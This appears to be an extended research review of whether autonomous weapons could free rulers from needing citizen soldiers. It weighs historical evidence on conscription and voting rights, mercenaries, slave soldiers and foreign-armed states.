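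James gives the example of the medieval aristocracy, which originally claimed political power because it did the fighting while others prayed or worked. After the nobles stopped fighting and moved to court, he writes, their rule lost its legitimacy. The parallel is helpful, but it suggests that this loss can be very slow. Thousands of French nobles were still defending their privileges in 1789, long after hired infantry had become central to European war, and it took a revolution to remove them.

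*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a blog essay on people's loss of leverage to AI, considers whether democracies might carry on even if they no longer needed their voters. It compares such a democracy to a spandrel, the space left over beside an arch, which nobody designed for its own sake, and argues that the arrangement would be fragile. But the essay also lists reasons its prediction might fail, and ranks the inertia of existing institutions as the most likely. This is a large concession, because if inertia can keep a democracy going, the fourth step may fail even where the first three hold.

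Craycraft worries instead that voters will lose control over war in particular. He borrows from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as the interaction of a government, an army and a people. In Craycraft's reading, public grief and debate slow a government down when it wants to fight. If it can send machines, no coffins appear on the evening news and politicians can start small wars without much opposition. He thinks the American volunteer force had already begun to distance voters from war.

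His conclusion also casts doubt on the third step. He warns that a state without the active support of its people may win battles of attrition but lack the strength for a long struggle. If so, rulers would still need the public's consent for war, even after they stopped needing citizens to fight.

### Three kinds of leverage

These writers often move between three ways in which ordinary people can constrain a ruler.

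- **Recruitment:** the ruler needs people to fight foreign enemies, and they can refuse to serve.
- **Obedience:** the ruler needs soldiers and police to carry out orders at home, and they can refuse to shoot or arrest people.
- **Revolt:** people can fight the state themselves, or make it expensive to govern them.

A ruler can be free of one of these problems and still have the others. A king with a small professional army may never need to conscript anyone, but his troops might still refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with perfectly obedient police may still need a million recruits to defend the border.

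In the simple version of Tilly's bargain, people have leverage over the state only because it needs recruits, though Tilly also gave revolt an important part. The villagers of Seysses came out with sabres and guns because the government wanted their men for the army, and their ability to revolt made recruits harder to take.

Smith's Quartz essay is mostly about revolt. He mentions that the rich might no longer need everyone else's labour, but adds that "what's really scary is when they don't fear the 99% either". He argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support to stay in power, whereas the owners of robot armies could ignore public opinion forever.

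Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy. He finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they still needed the help of NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi four years later. Defenders of the theory reply that citizens don't have to be able to win, as long as they would be hard to suppress. Von Knebel isn't persuaded, but gun ownership is a poor test of how much trouble a population can cause, since people can also strike, riot or fill the streets. He himself reports that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany widened the vote to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

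Automated weapons could also reduce a government's need for its citizens as soldiers while giving it more reason to fear them as rebels. Von Knebel notes a prediction that non-state groups will have fully autonomous weapons within about two decades. He thinks a government could then still have a reason to appease its citizens with the vote, though dangerous weapons would be widespread.

The argument about obedience is clearest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes a dictator building a military and police force of drones and robots that obey with total loyalty and suppress uprisings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from,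 because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* says robot soldiers might be "willing to follow orders that human soldiers would balk at". According to a footnote in the post, an older way around this problem is for rulers to recruit enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police. Autonomous weapons would let rulers do something similar on a much larger scale. One reader of the post argued that machines could not hold down a hostile country unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the population.

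The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Cites Tilly? | Levers it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's Quartz essay | No | Mainly revolt |
| James in Project Syndicate | No | Recruitment |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, the 1990 book | All three |
| Von Knebel | No | Mainly recruitment; also cheaper suppression of revolt |
| *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* | No | All three |
| Craycraft in Small Wars Journal | No; uses Clausewitz | Recruitment |

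Each lever needs its own evidence. If historians showed that conscription never won anyone the vote, Smith's fear of tyranny enforced by robots would largely stand. Machines that proved useless for controlling a city could still replace conscripts in a war at sea.

### How much would a ruler concede?

A small model with invented numbers shows how the recruitment lever works. Suppose a ruler wants an army, and his subjects will serve willingly only if he grants them a right he would rather not grant. He has up to four alternatives: force them to serve, hire outsiders, use machines, or do without the army. Each has a cost, which covers everything he loses by choosing it rather than having a willing army, including money, unrest, poor performance and lost territory. He will concede at most the cost of his cheapest alternative:

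maximum concession = min(coercion, outsiders, machines, going without)

| Alternative | Cost without machines | Cost with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce recruits | 40 | 40 |
| Hire outsiders | 60 | 60 |
| Use machines | not available | 10 |
| Go without the force | 100 | 100 |
| **Most the ruler will concede** | **40** | **10** |

Before the machines arrive, the ruler would lose 40 by using coercion, so he would grant a right that loses him 30 but refuse one that loses him 45. Once he can use machines and lose only 10, he would refuse both.

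The model suggests that the second step of the argument uses the wrong test. Machines can reduce subjects' leverage without fighting better than people, as long as they cost the ruler less, including their failures, than his cheapest existing alternative. Machines at 50 would change nothing here, because he could already coerce recruits for 40. If coercion cost only 5, machines at 10 would change nothing either, because his subjects already had hardly any leverage. The people with most to lose are those who are hard to coerce and whom outsiders can't easily replace.

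Rulers can also escape the bargain without autonomous weapons. James observes that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenary groups, prisoners and men from Russia's peripheral populations for his war in Ukraine, to avoid calling on the residents of Moscow and St Petersburg. He is partly hiring outsiders and partly coercing the people least able to resist. AI could also lower the cost of coercion. If surveillance let the police find every draft evader, that cost might fall from 40 to 15, and the most the ruler would concede would fall with it, even if people still did all the fighting.

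The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the ruler as one person who knows all the costs and can get the whole army from any single source, though real governments mix conscripts, volunteers, foreigners and machines. It leaves out everything else he needs from his subjects, such as taxes and work. It also gives only an upper limit on what subjects can gain. Those who can't organize a joint refusal may get nothing, however badly the ruler needs them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes the same point about medieval peasants, who grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to use that leverage.

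Most importantly, the model covers a ruler's decision to grant a right but leaves out the losses he might suffer by taking it back. Suppose he granted the vote to raise an army, at a cost of 30, and machines can now supply that army for 10. Abolishing the vote would save him 20, but he would keep it if abolition set off strikes and mutinies that cost him 50. Machines that only fight foreign enemies would not reduce that 50, but machines that could also police the streets and run the factories might.

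## Did mass armies in fact bring political rights?

Tilly's 1990 book makes claims that history could refute, but only some of them concern rights. One that does not is his proposal that the major moments in the growth of European states corresponded to war and preparation for war, which would be wrong if states had mostly grown in long stretches of peace. Two of his other claims do bear on rights:

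- As war became more expensive, rulers had to bargain more, and the bargaining produced or strengthened representative assemblies. Assemblies that lost power while armies grew would count against this.
- Recruiting large forces directly from the population helped to make citizenship broad. If countries that conscripted their men were no quicker to give them the vote, that would count against it.

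The second claim matters more for the argument about automated armies, and researchers have tested it more carefully.

### Assemblies before the mass army

The claim that large armies gave rise to representative assemblies fits the evidence poorly. Stuurman points out that these assemblies were medieval and predate the large armies that Tilly used to explain them. Between 1500 and 1800, as armies grew, assemblies in most of Europe lost power. France's military effort in the seventeenth century weakened its assemblies, the Prussian army helped to found absolutism, and the Thirty Years War pushed the Habsburg lands toward absolutism too. England and the Netherlands were the main exceptions, and Stuurman thinks the English parliament won its struggle with the crown partly because England, as an island kingdom, had no standing army. He cites a comparative study by Brian Downing, who concluded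 that heavy military mobilization generally favoured absolutism over constitutional government.

Tilly saw the difficulty and wrote that bargaining ranged from "co-optation with privilege to massive armed repression", and that rulers in France and Prussia bypassed the old assemblies for several centuries. Stuurman replies that "bargaining" loses its meaning if it includes crushing a revolt. He is right that a claim this broad is almost impossible to refute.

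But early modern rulers mostly fought with hired soldiers. Even the famous national army of Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden had only 3,000 Swedes among its 85,000 men in 1633, according to the historian Michael Martoccio. The growth of such armies can't show what happens when a ruler needs his own subjects to fight. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) make the same reply to Downing in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, since they expect war to lead to democracy only when states fight with conscripts.

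Other critics doubt that war made states. Hendrik Spruyt and Scott Abramson question whether it eliminated small states as Tilly thought, while Thomas Ertman, Philip Gorski and Deborah Boucoyannis give more weight to religion or institutions rulers inherited. In a post on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Daniel Nexon replies that Tilly's thesis would be in doubt only if war and mobilization had mainly weakened central government across Europe, not just broken particular states. Martoccio thinks military historians have shown roughly that for the centuries before 1650.

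This dispute has little effect on the claim about rights. A state could have inherited its tax office from an efficient medieval kingdom and still have had to offer its conscripts the vote in 1917.

### Conscription and the vote

The idea that mass service brings concessions is older than Tilly's work. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the share of a population that serves in its armed forces, or is needed by them, the *military participation ratio*, and argued that societies become more equal as it rises. He reasoned that passive resistance is "most dangerous to the ruling group when the state is fighting for survival". His examples included the Roman Republic and China between 480 and 221 BC, when rival kingdoms fought with mass infantry. But that period in China ended with an empire whose subjects had no say in how it was run, which suggests a weakness in the idea, since soldiers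 can become more equal to one another without gaining power over their ruler.

In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth trace a bargain over military service from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. But case histories can't show how often such bargains failed, which would require a sample that includes the failures.

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) combined a year-by-year record, starting in 1817, of which countries relied on conscription with a record of when each country gave the vote to new classes of men. They left out the years after a country had enfranchised all its men, since no further extension to men was possible. That left 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) and 47 extensions of the vote, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

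Conscription by itself made no significant difference. The effect appeared only when a conscript army was at war:

| | Chance of extending the male vote in a given year | Chance over four such years |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription, in war or peace | 1.5% | 6% |
| Conscription, in peace | 2.3% | 9% |
| Conscription, in war | 11.9% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the yearly figures and assumes that each year is independent. The result held up when Ingesson and colleagues allowed for income, urbanization, land inequality, oil and mineral revenue, and lasting differences between countries. An earlier study by Stephan Pfaffenzeller found that conscription had no effect on democracy, but he mostly compared countries with one another rather than with their own past, so he could easily have missed an effect that appears only in wartime.

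The fivefold jump between peace and war is large, but it rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, divided among many combinations of war and conscription. The study also counts any conflict with 1,000 battle deaths in a year as a war, and states that fight with conscripts are probably in bigger wars, on average, than states that fight with professionals. Some of the effect may therefore come from the shortages, strikes and weakened governments that big wars bring however a state recruits. Even on the highest estimate, a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts had a less than even chance of extending the vote.

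Adam Przeworski, who compiled the suffrage data with his collaborators, had argued that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. Ingesson and colleagues tried to distinguish this motive from a bargain in which men got the vote in return for military service. Conscripts are most dangerous to their own government just after a war, when they have stopped fighting the enemy but have not yet been sent home. A government that feared them should then concede more than the vote, such as real elections or a cabinet that answers to parliament. But across 6,317 country-years that began under authoritarian rule, the researchers found no link between conscription and a transition to democracy, even right after a war. They concluded that governments extended the vote to compensate soldiers rather than to prevent a revolt.

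This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a frightened government might grant the vote in order to keep the rest of its power. Ingesson and colleagues cite Germany as a case of the bargain, since Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, just after a war that conscripts had fought. (The North German states had used the same rule since 1867.) Ticchi and Vindigni cite Germany as a country that withheld democracy. Real power lay with the upper chamber, which Prussia controlled, and Prussia's own voting system gave most of the weight to the rich. Both descriptions are right, because German conscripts got the vote but it gave them little control over their government.

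Britain gave many more men the vote in 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription. It introduced conscription only during the First World War, and dropped the property test for male voters near the war's end.

### The world wars

The world wars seem to offer the strongest evidence of a bargain. Between 1914 and 1918 Britain mobilized 6.2 million men, or 13 percent of its population, while Germany and France each drafted about 20 percent. Of the nine European countries that Ticchi and Vindigni list, six reached universal suffrage, for women as well as men, between 1915 and 1919, and the other three between 1946 and 1948.

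They also report that in 1910 only 22 percent of Germans, 18 percent of the British and 8 percent of Italians could vote. These figures make the change look bigger than it was for men, because they are shares of the whole population, including women and children. The figure for France was 29 percent, although practically all French men could already vote.

Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, four of the six countries that made these reforms between 1915 and 1919, stayed neutral in the First World War. The war may still have sped up reform there, since neutral states called up men to guard their frontiers, and by 1918 there were revolutions in neighbouring countries. But anyone who sees these reforms as a reward for fighting has to explain why countries that did no fighting made them at the same time.

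Women's suffrage raises a similar problem. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women won the vote in return for war work, such as replacing men in the factories. Ingesson and colleagues also think the British Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918 mainly because of their part in the war effort. But the act covered only women over 30 who met a property test, which left out many of the younger women who had done the work. French women, who had kept a more heavily mobilized country running, did not get the vote until the mid-1940s.

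Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and reforms that enfranchised only women. They had expected none, because almost no state drafted women, and they took the result as a sign that the link for men was real. But the result doesn't show whether war work helped women, because they included reforms that enfranchised both sexes, such as the British one, in the analysis of men.

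Canada made the exchange of votes for military service unusually explicit. In 1917 its government needed conscripts, but the public did not support conscription. The government passed a law giving the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, soldiers under 21 and Indigenous soldiers. The law rewarded individuals for serving but did not extend the vote to the groups they came from. Most other First Nations people could not vote in federal elections until 1960.

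### Why pay soldiers in votes?

An elite would normally give up much less power by granting soldiers a pension than by granting them the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni argue, in an explanation von Knebel borrowed, that elites concede the vote because soldiers can't trust a promise of money to be kept once the danger has passed. In Ticchi and Vindigni's formal model, elites concede the vote when the threat from abroad is moderate, not when it is greatest.

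A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a pension large enough to make conscripts fight hard costs the elite 10 a year, and democracy costs it 30 because voters raise taxes. If the elite breaks its promise, the conscripts won't fight hard in the next war and the country will lose. The chance of war in a given year is 20 percent soon after the last war, but only 2 percent after a long peace.

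| Elite's loss from a defeat | Expected yearly loss from breaking a promise soon after a war | Expected yearly loss after a long peace | What the elite concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| 200 | 40 | 4 | The vote |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | A pension |

In the middle row, the elite would pay the pension soon after a war, when stopping would save 10 but risk 40. After a long peace, stopping would risk only 4, so the elite would stop. The soldiers can foresee this, so the offer of a pension doesn't motivate them. They can believe a promise to grant the vote as soon as the war ends, because breaking it then would save the elite 30 but risk 40. Once they have the vote, they can protect their own pensions. In the bottom row, defeat would be so terrible that the elite would keep paying pensions even in a long peace, so it can buy the soldiers' effort without giving up power.

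The full model counts the losses of all future years. In it, the vote matters only when fighting demands a large enough sacrifice from the soldier, because a smaller sacrifice requires a smaller reward, which is easier to promise credibly.

Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain Germany. Prussia had enemies on several sides and no natural frontiers. After Napoleon beat its army at Jena in 1806, it abolished serfdom, set up representative bodies in the towns, and in 1814 made men liable for five years in the standing army and fourteen in the militia. Under Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. It built the most comprehensive welfare system in the world without letting voters choose the government. In 1917, with the outcome of the war in doubt, the Kaiser promised to replace Prussia's unequal voting system after the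 war. Defeat and revolution came first, so it is not known whether he would have done so.

The story fits the countries Ticchi and Vindigni discuss, but they chose those countries to illustrate their model, so the fit doesn't test it. It is also hard to say in advance which threats count as moderate. After 1871, France faced a stronger Germany on its border and adopted conscription, but it did so as a democratic republic.

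### Taxes on the rich

Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilization for mass warfare also led to demands for higher taxes on the wealthy, to share the burden of the war more fairly. According to the politics site Good Authority, they reason that richer people are more likely to escape the draft through deferments, exemptions or age, and may also profit from the war.

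The two political scientists studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries to see when governments taxed the rich heavily, according to Michigan Radio. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports that in 1900, top income tax rates were lower on average in the rich countries where all men could vote than in those where not all men could. Top rates also didn't rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. These findings count against the usual explanation, that poorer people voted for heavy taxes on the rich once they could.

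Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion in a study of a large sample of OECD countries, featured in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She found that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served led to substantial increases in top tax rates, and concluded that progressive taxation came from the demands of war, not from democracy.

These studies are good evidence that mass armies brought some benefit to the people who served in them. They also cast doubt on Ticchi and Vindigni's model, which assumes that voters tax the rich as heavily as possible. If the vote alone didn't raise taxes on the rich, soldiers had less reason to see it as a guarantee that a government would keep its promises. They may have used the vote to get other things, such as pensions paid out of general taxation, which would not show up in a study of top tax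 rates.

Conscripts didn't always win political rights, or even higher taxes on the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised these taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the very high rates of the postwar decades will return. *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of their later book, explains that without mass warfare people can't demand compensation for its burdens, though they might still demand it for other unfairness that the state creates.

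### Soldiers who gained little

Prussia drafted serfs for much of the eighteenth century without freeing them. Under a system it set up in 1733, each regiment took recruits from its own district, and its officers often came from the noble class that owned the estates. A serf could therefore serve under his landlord's relatives, so military service probably strengthened the landlords' hold on him. The crown had needed obedient soldiers, and it freed the serfs only after an army recruited this way lost at Jena, when it wanted men with some reason to fight.

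Twentieth-century dictatorships conscripted people on a far larger scale. Tens of millions served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War, and the survivors came home to the same one-party state. In Argentina, which had conscription for most of the century, the armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription protected democracies in general, and found no effect on the chance of a coup or any other slide into authoritarian rule. French conscripts helped defeat a military revolt against Charles de Gaulle by refusing to obey their immediate superiors, but conscripts in Chile helped carry out the coup of 1973. To stop a coup, conscripts have to oppose it and then refuse orders together, and collective refusal is difficult in an army that functions well.

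The colonial powers could recruit people who were not part of the electorate. More than a million Indians served in the First World War. Britain's 1919 reforms let a small, propertied minority of Indians vote for provincial councils, while London kept control of the central government. That same year, British officials in India extended their wartime powers to detain people without trial.

France treated two groups of West Africans differently. The people of four old coastal towns in Senegal already elected a deputy to the French parliament, and in 1914 they chose Blaise Diagne, the first Black African to hold the seat. Diagne offered the townspeople's military service in exchange for secure citizenship, and parliament agreed in 1916. France also recruited far more men from the interior, usually by force, and they remained subjects without a vote.

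Black men in the United States won the vote after the Civil War, but most of those in the South later lost it. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union, and Republicans cited their service in arguing for the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which barred states from denying men the vote because of race. After the federal government stopped enforcing this right in the South, white politicians there used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to drive most Black men off the rolls. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, mostly in segregated units. Many who went home to the South could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed after years of mass protest.

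### When did service pay?

Several of these failures occurred because rulers could easily coerce men into service through landlords, village chiefs and secret police. But coercion works better at filling ranks than at getting men to fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni's bargain depends on that difference, because officers can't observe how hard each man is trying. The Prussian serfs fit this account, since they got their freedom when the state decided it needed willing soldiers. The Soviet army fits less well. Its soldiers fought extremely hard for a government that conceded them very little power, perhaps because the invader was so murderous that they needed no other reason.

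Organization mattered as well, and it usually came from outside the army. Working-class movements across Europe already had parties, unions and newspapers when they demanded political participation in exchange for taking part in the war. The Senegalese townsmen had a deputy in Paris, while the men from the interior had no one there to bargain for them. Janoski (1998), in *Momentous Change in Citizenship over Centuries*, quotes the sociologist Bryan Turner, who thought that social movements had their greatest effect on citizenship during war. This suggests that war mostly created an opportunity for people who were already making demands.

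The opening was also more useful to people with allies in power. Republicans in Congress needed Black votes in the South after 1865. Black men lost the vote when those allies gave up on them, despite the deaths of Black soldiers in the Civil War. Dorr and Shin's result for taxes is consistent with this, since soldiers got less where the rich were strong enough to refuse.

Apart from that last result, these distinctions come from comparing a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are a poor basis for predicting exactly which conscripts would win the vote. But they make it unlikely that a ruler's need for soldiers was ever enough by itself to bring political rights.

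### How strong is the premise?

The argument about automated armies starts from the claim that rulers conceded rights because they needed people to fight. The claim is much better supported for wartime, when governments that relied on conscripts were several times more likely to give the vote to men who lacked it. As a general claim, it is false for most conscripts in most years.

These men might have got the vote anyway. Ingesson and colleagues estimate that countries without conscription had only a 1.5 percent chance of extending the vote each year, but at a constant rate that gives about a 60 percent chance of at least one extension in 60 years. Those countries still needed soldiers, and many had neighbours with mass armies, so the estimate can't be used to predict what would happen in a world without soldiers. Still, it suggests that conscript wars mainly brought forward reforms that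 other pressures could also have produced.

In countries that were already democracies, conscription made no detectable difference to whether democracy survived. But every country in the data still had to find people willing or obliged to fight, and a state with an automated military might not have to.

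## What happened where rulers raised armies without bargaining with their subjects?

Rulers in the past always needed people to fight their wars, but many avoided relying on their own subjects. Some hired foreigners, some bought slaves and trained them as soldiers, and some accepted weapons and money from a stronger state. Each method let rulers avoid some of the bargaining that Tilly described.

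### Soldiers for hire

Between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, Italian city-states replaced their citizen armies with foreign mercenaries. Rulers already knew that mercenaries had a bad reputation, and Machiavelli later called them "useless and dangerous". *The golden age of mercenaries*, which compares Venice and Florence, attributes the choice to each ruler's political circumstances. For instance, a ruler whose city was full of feuding factions might have hesitated to arm citizens from a rival faction.

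Across much of Europe after 1400, rulers who hired soldiers through contractors needed fewer recruits from among their own subjects but a lot of money. This gave leverage to people with cash and connections. Tilly told Vries and van den Hoven in the interview *In gesprek met Charles Tilly* that the bourgeoisie organized the markets in which war makers bought soldiers, arms, supplies and transport. Lenders could also turn against a ruler who cheated them. Tilly noted that the French crown's failure to pay interest on its Paris bonds helped push the city's bourgeoisie into opposition during the Fronde, the civil wars of 1648 to 1653.

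The captains gained leverage as well. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to defend it in the 1440s, but he changed sides, starved the city into surrender and became its duke in 1450.

Most other people paid for the soldiers and suffered from them. Rulers often expected troops to live by looting, and many soldiers kept robbing people as bandits after they were dismissed. In 1576, Spain's unpaid soldiers in the Netherlands mutinied and sacked Antwerp, killing thousands of people. Within days, provinces that had been quarrelling agreed to drive the Spanish troops out. Philip II of Spain had not needed Netherlanders to fill his army, but he still had to deal with their revolt.

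### Genoa and the Dutch Republic

In a few places the people who paid for the army also ran the government. Lane's economics of protection helps explain why merchants were willing to pay. Suppose a merchant pays his own government 10 pounds for protection that gives him access to foreign markets, while his competitors pay theirs 15 pounds for the same thing. Lane called this 5-pound advantage a protection rent. Merchants in power therefore had good reason to want military force that was cheap and helped trade.

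Genoa's creditors formed the Casa di San Giorgio in 1407, a bank that collected many of the city's taxes and governed Corsica for much of the century after 1453. Genoese nobles owned war galleys and rented them out. In 1528 Andrea Doria, the greatest of these owners, took his fleet from French to Spanish service and reorganized Genoa's government around a single register of noble families.

The Dutch Republic fought on land largely with English, Scottish, German and other foreign troops. Its regents paid these troops punctually, partly out of heavy taxes on everyday goods such as beer. The regents were a merchant oligarchy that filled vacancies on the town councils from its own circle. Tilly thought that where a state used force mainly to protect its merchants, as Venice and Holland did, oligarchies of the protected classes tended to dominate later politics.

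The regents were still vulnerable at home. In 1650, after Holland began dismissing troops to save money, the stadtholder William II, who commanded the army, sent it against Amsterdam and forced the city to make concessions. In 1672, as a French army overran much of the country, the regents lost control of their towns. They could hire foreigners to defend the frontier, but they relied on townsmen to keep order in the streets, and members of the civic militia in The Hague helped lynch Johan de Witt, the republic's leading politician, and his brother.

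### Why rulers turned to their own people

Tilly pointed to the rising cost of mercenaries and the danger they posed when their pay was late. After 1793, France also showed how effective an army raised at home could be.

Janice Thomson, a political scientist, paid more attention to the governments whose people sold their services. Her book *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* shows that until about 1900 states were far from the only legitimate users of force across borders. According to Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a blog post about the book, states took serious steps against mercenaries, pirates and private merchant armies only gradually. One reason Thomson gives is neutrality, since a government whose citizens fought for a foreign king risked being drawn into his war. The United States restricted foreign recruiting on its soil in 1794, Britain passed a law against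 foreign enlistment in 1819, and other states did much the same.

Most of these laws came after France had begun conscripting its own men, so they better explain why mercenaries did not return than why rulers first stopped relying on them. Deborah Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* objects to explaining the shift to citizen armies simply as a requirement of the international system. Small professional armies that hired foreigners also won wars, so rulers had more than one workable option.

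If Thomson is right, ordinary people's leverage in the nineteenth century depended partly on governments closing the market in foreign soldiers. Governments have never closed the weapons market to the same extent, so a ruler who wanted to replace recruits with machines might be able to buy the machines abroad.

### Soldiers bought as slaves

From the ninth century, rulers in the Islamic world went further than hiring soldiers and bought boys and young men from outside their own lands, at first mostly Turks from the steppe. The rulers converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no family in the country and owed their position to their master. A ruler with enough of them could largely ignore local nobles and peasants when he went to war.

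A ruler who relied on mamluks, or slave soldiers, could not ignore them. Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861. In 1250, an Egyptian sultan's mamluks killed his heir and took power, and men recruited in the same way ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517. These rulers kept buying boys as new recruits and largely shut their own sons out of the military elite. Civilians paid taxes to support the army but had almost no part in it.

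In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney (2013) compared how long Christian kings and Muslim sultans ruled. Their reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but kings later lasted longer. Blaydes and Chaney argue that kings had to bargain with the lords who supplied their soldiers, and that the resulting limits on royal power made politics more stable. Sultans with mamluks, or slave soldiers, had less need to bargain with local notables. The two regions differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of slave soldiers. It also concerns bargains with elites, not with peasants, who had little say in either region.

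The mamluk case shows that a regime with a separate army need not collapse quickly. Individual sultans fell often, but the system lasted more than 250 years, and its army defeated the Mongols at Ain Jalut in 1260.

### States armed from outside

Tilly ended his 1985 essay with the states that emerged from decolonization, which he thought had acquired their armies in a fundamentally different way from older European states. The agreements European rulers made while building their armies constrained them, because courts and assemblies could obstruct a ruler and subjects could withdraw credit, services and expertise.

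Many new states instead got weapons, training and military organization from a great power in return for commodities, an alliance or both. As Sørensen notes in *War and State-Making* (2001), war built states above all by forcing power-holders to extract resources effectively. A government that receives military support from abroad can extract less from its subjects, and so avoid some of the quarrels that allowed European subjects to set conditions.

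Outside powers often guaranteed the new states' borders too. A client state could therefore survive even if its army was poor at fighting foreign armies, and its soldiers could concentrate on politics at home. Tilly concluded that these armies were "powerful, unconstrained organisations" that easily overshadowed everything else in the country, and that their officers had strong incentives to seize power.

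Tilly saw a European precedent in Spain. Where a state made war with relatively little extraction, protection or internal state making, its armed forces gained a larger and more independent role in politics. The Spanish crown could draw on American silver and foreign loans, which helps explain why Iberia was an exception to the pattern Tilly described in 1995, in which military growth usually reduced the army's independence.

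Togo shows how little force a coup could need. At independence in 1960, it had an army of a few hundred men. In January 1963, veterans of the French colonial army, angry that President Sylvanus Olympio would not take them into the new army, overthrew and killed him. France had trained these men for its own wars, and Togo had few other organizations able to stop them.

In MERIP's *War and State Power* (1991), written after the Gulf War, Tilly estimated that people in about 40 percent of the world's states had lived in recent decades under regimes where the military ruled openly or had great autonomous power. He wrote that the coup became the most common way for power to change hands outside the West during the 1960s and 1970s. He also wrote that civil wars became more frequent after 1945, and that civilian deaths caused by states came to rival deaths in combat.

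In the last chapter of his 1990 book, Tilly considered three explanations for military rule. Civilian institutions might have failed, outside support might have made armies too strong for their domestic rivals, or armies might never have gone through the negotiation that contained their European counterparts. The difference between the last two matters in practice. If foreign support is the problem, cutting it off should weaken the army fairly soon. If the problem is a missing history of bargaining, cutting off support won't create the courts and assemblies that bargaining might have produced.

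### The Middle East

Tilly's most detailed figures are for the Middle East, which by the mid-1980s was receiving about half of the arms shipped to non-Western countries. MERIP gives military spending as a percentage of national income:

| | 1960 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.9 | 19.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Iran | 4.5 | 20.0 |
| Iraq | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| Whole region | 5.6 | 18.1 |

These countries were militarized, but they don't fit the claim about soldiers taking power very well. Foreign weapons may strengthen an army without putting its generals in government. In 1986, Israel had an elected government, a royal family ruled Saudi Arabia, and clerics dominated Iran. Saddam Hussein, who had never been a career soldier, ruled Iraq through the Baath Party. The party had come to power in a coup, but Saddam then kept the officers under close control.

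Even with supplies from abroad, these states still needed their own people to fight. In 1986, one Iraqi in 20 was serving in the armed forces, and in Israel and Syria the share was more than one in 30. Iraq and Syria were dictatorships that conscripted huge numbers of men without giving them any control over the government. Foreign suppliers mostly provided hardware and expertise, so we can learn more from these countries about rulers who need less from their taxpayers and arms makers than about rulers who need no recruits.

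### Evidence since Tilly

*The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, describes the best direct test of the idea that advanced weapons helped rulers escape the bargain. They recorded when each country adopted 29 important arms technologies since the early nineteenth century. In Western Europe, military and civilian technology developed together, often in the same firms. Krupp and Vickers, for example, made steel before they made guns. By the time governments had the new weapons, they also faced a growing middle class that demanded political rights. Most other countries got the weapons at a much earlier stage of development, a mismatch that Hariri and Wingender call a *coercive imbalance*.

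Among autocracies with similar incomes, those with weapons more advanced than the median were half as likely to become democracies. Popular resistance made democratization more likely only where weapons were not ahead of the economy. In a panel of countries from 1850 to 2010, having weapons ahead of the economy was also associated with more frequent violent repression, fewer investments in things like censuses, and more corrupt bureaucracies.

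Dictators who expect trouble may buy more weapons, so the correlation could run partly the other way, but Hariri and Wingender say their evidence points to a causal effect of the weapons. They are less convincing when they argue that twentieth-century arms made the mass army obsolete and so broke the link between conscription and representation. The largest armies in history fought the Second World War with tanks and aircraft. Their results are stronger evidence that weapons helped rulers repress people than that weapons freed rulers from needing recruits.

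The type of foreign help matters too. In *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol*, Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley (2017) used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that coups became more likely as the United States trained more of a country's officers. They argue that a government can shift some other kinds of aid towards protecting itself from a coup, but that soldiers keep the skills they learn. In *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu (2015) studied Colombia and found that when American military aid rose, attacks by paramilitaries, who often colluded with the army, increased more in municipalities that had army bases. Colombia's government stayed civilian throughout, so outside military support can hurt ordinary people without leading to military rule.

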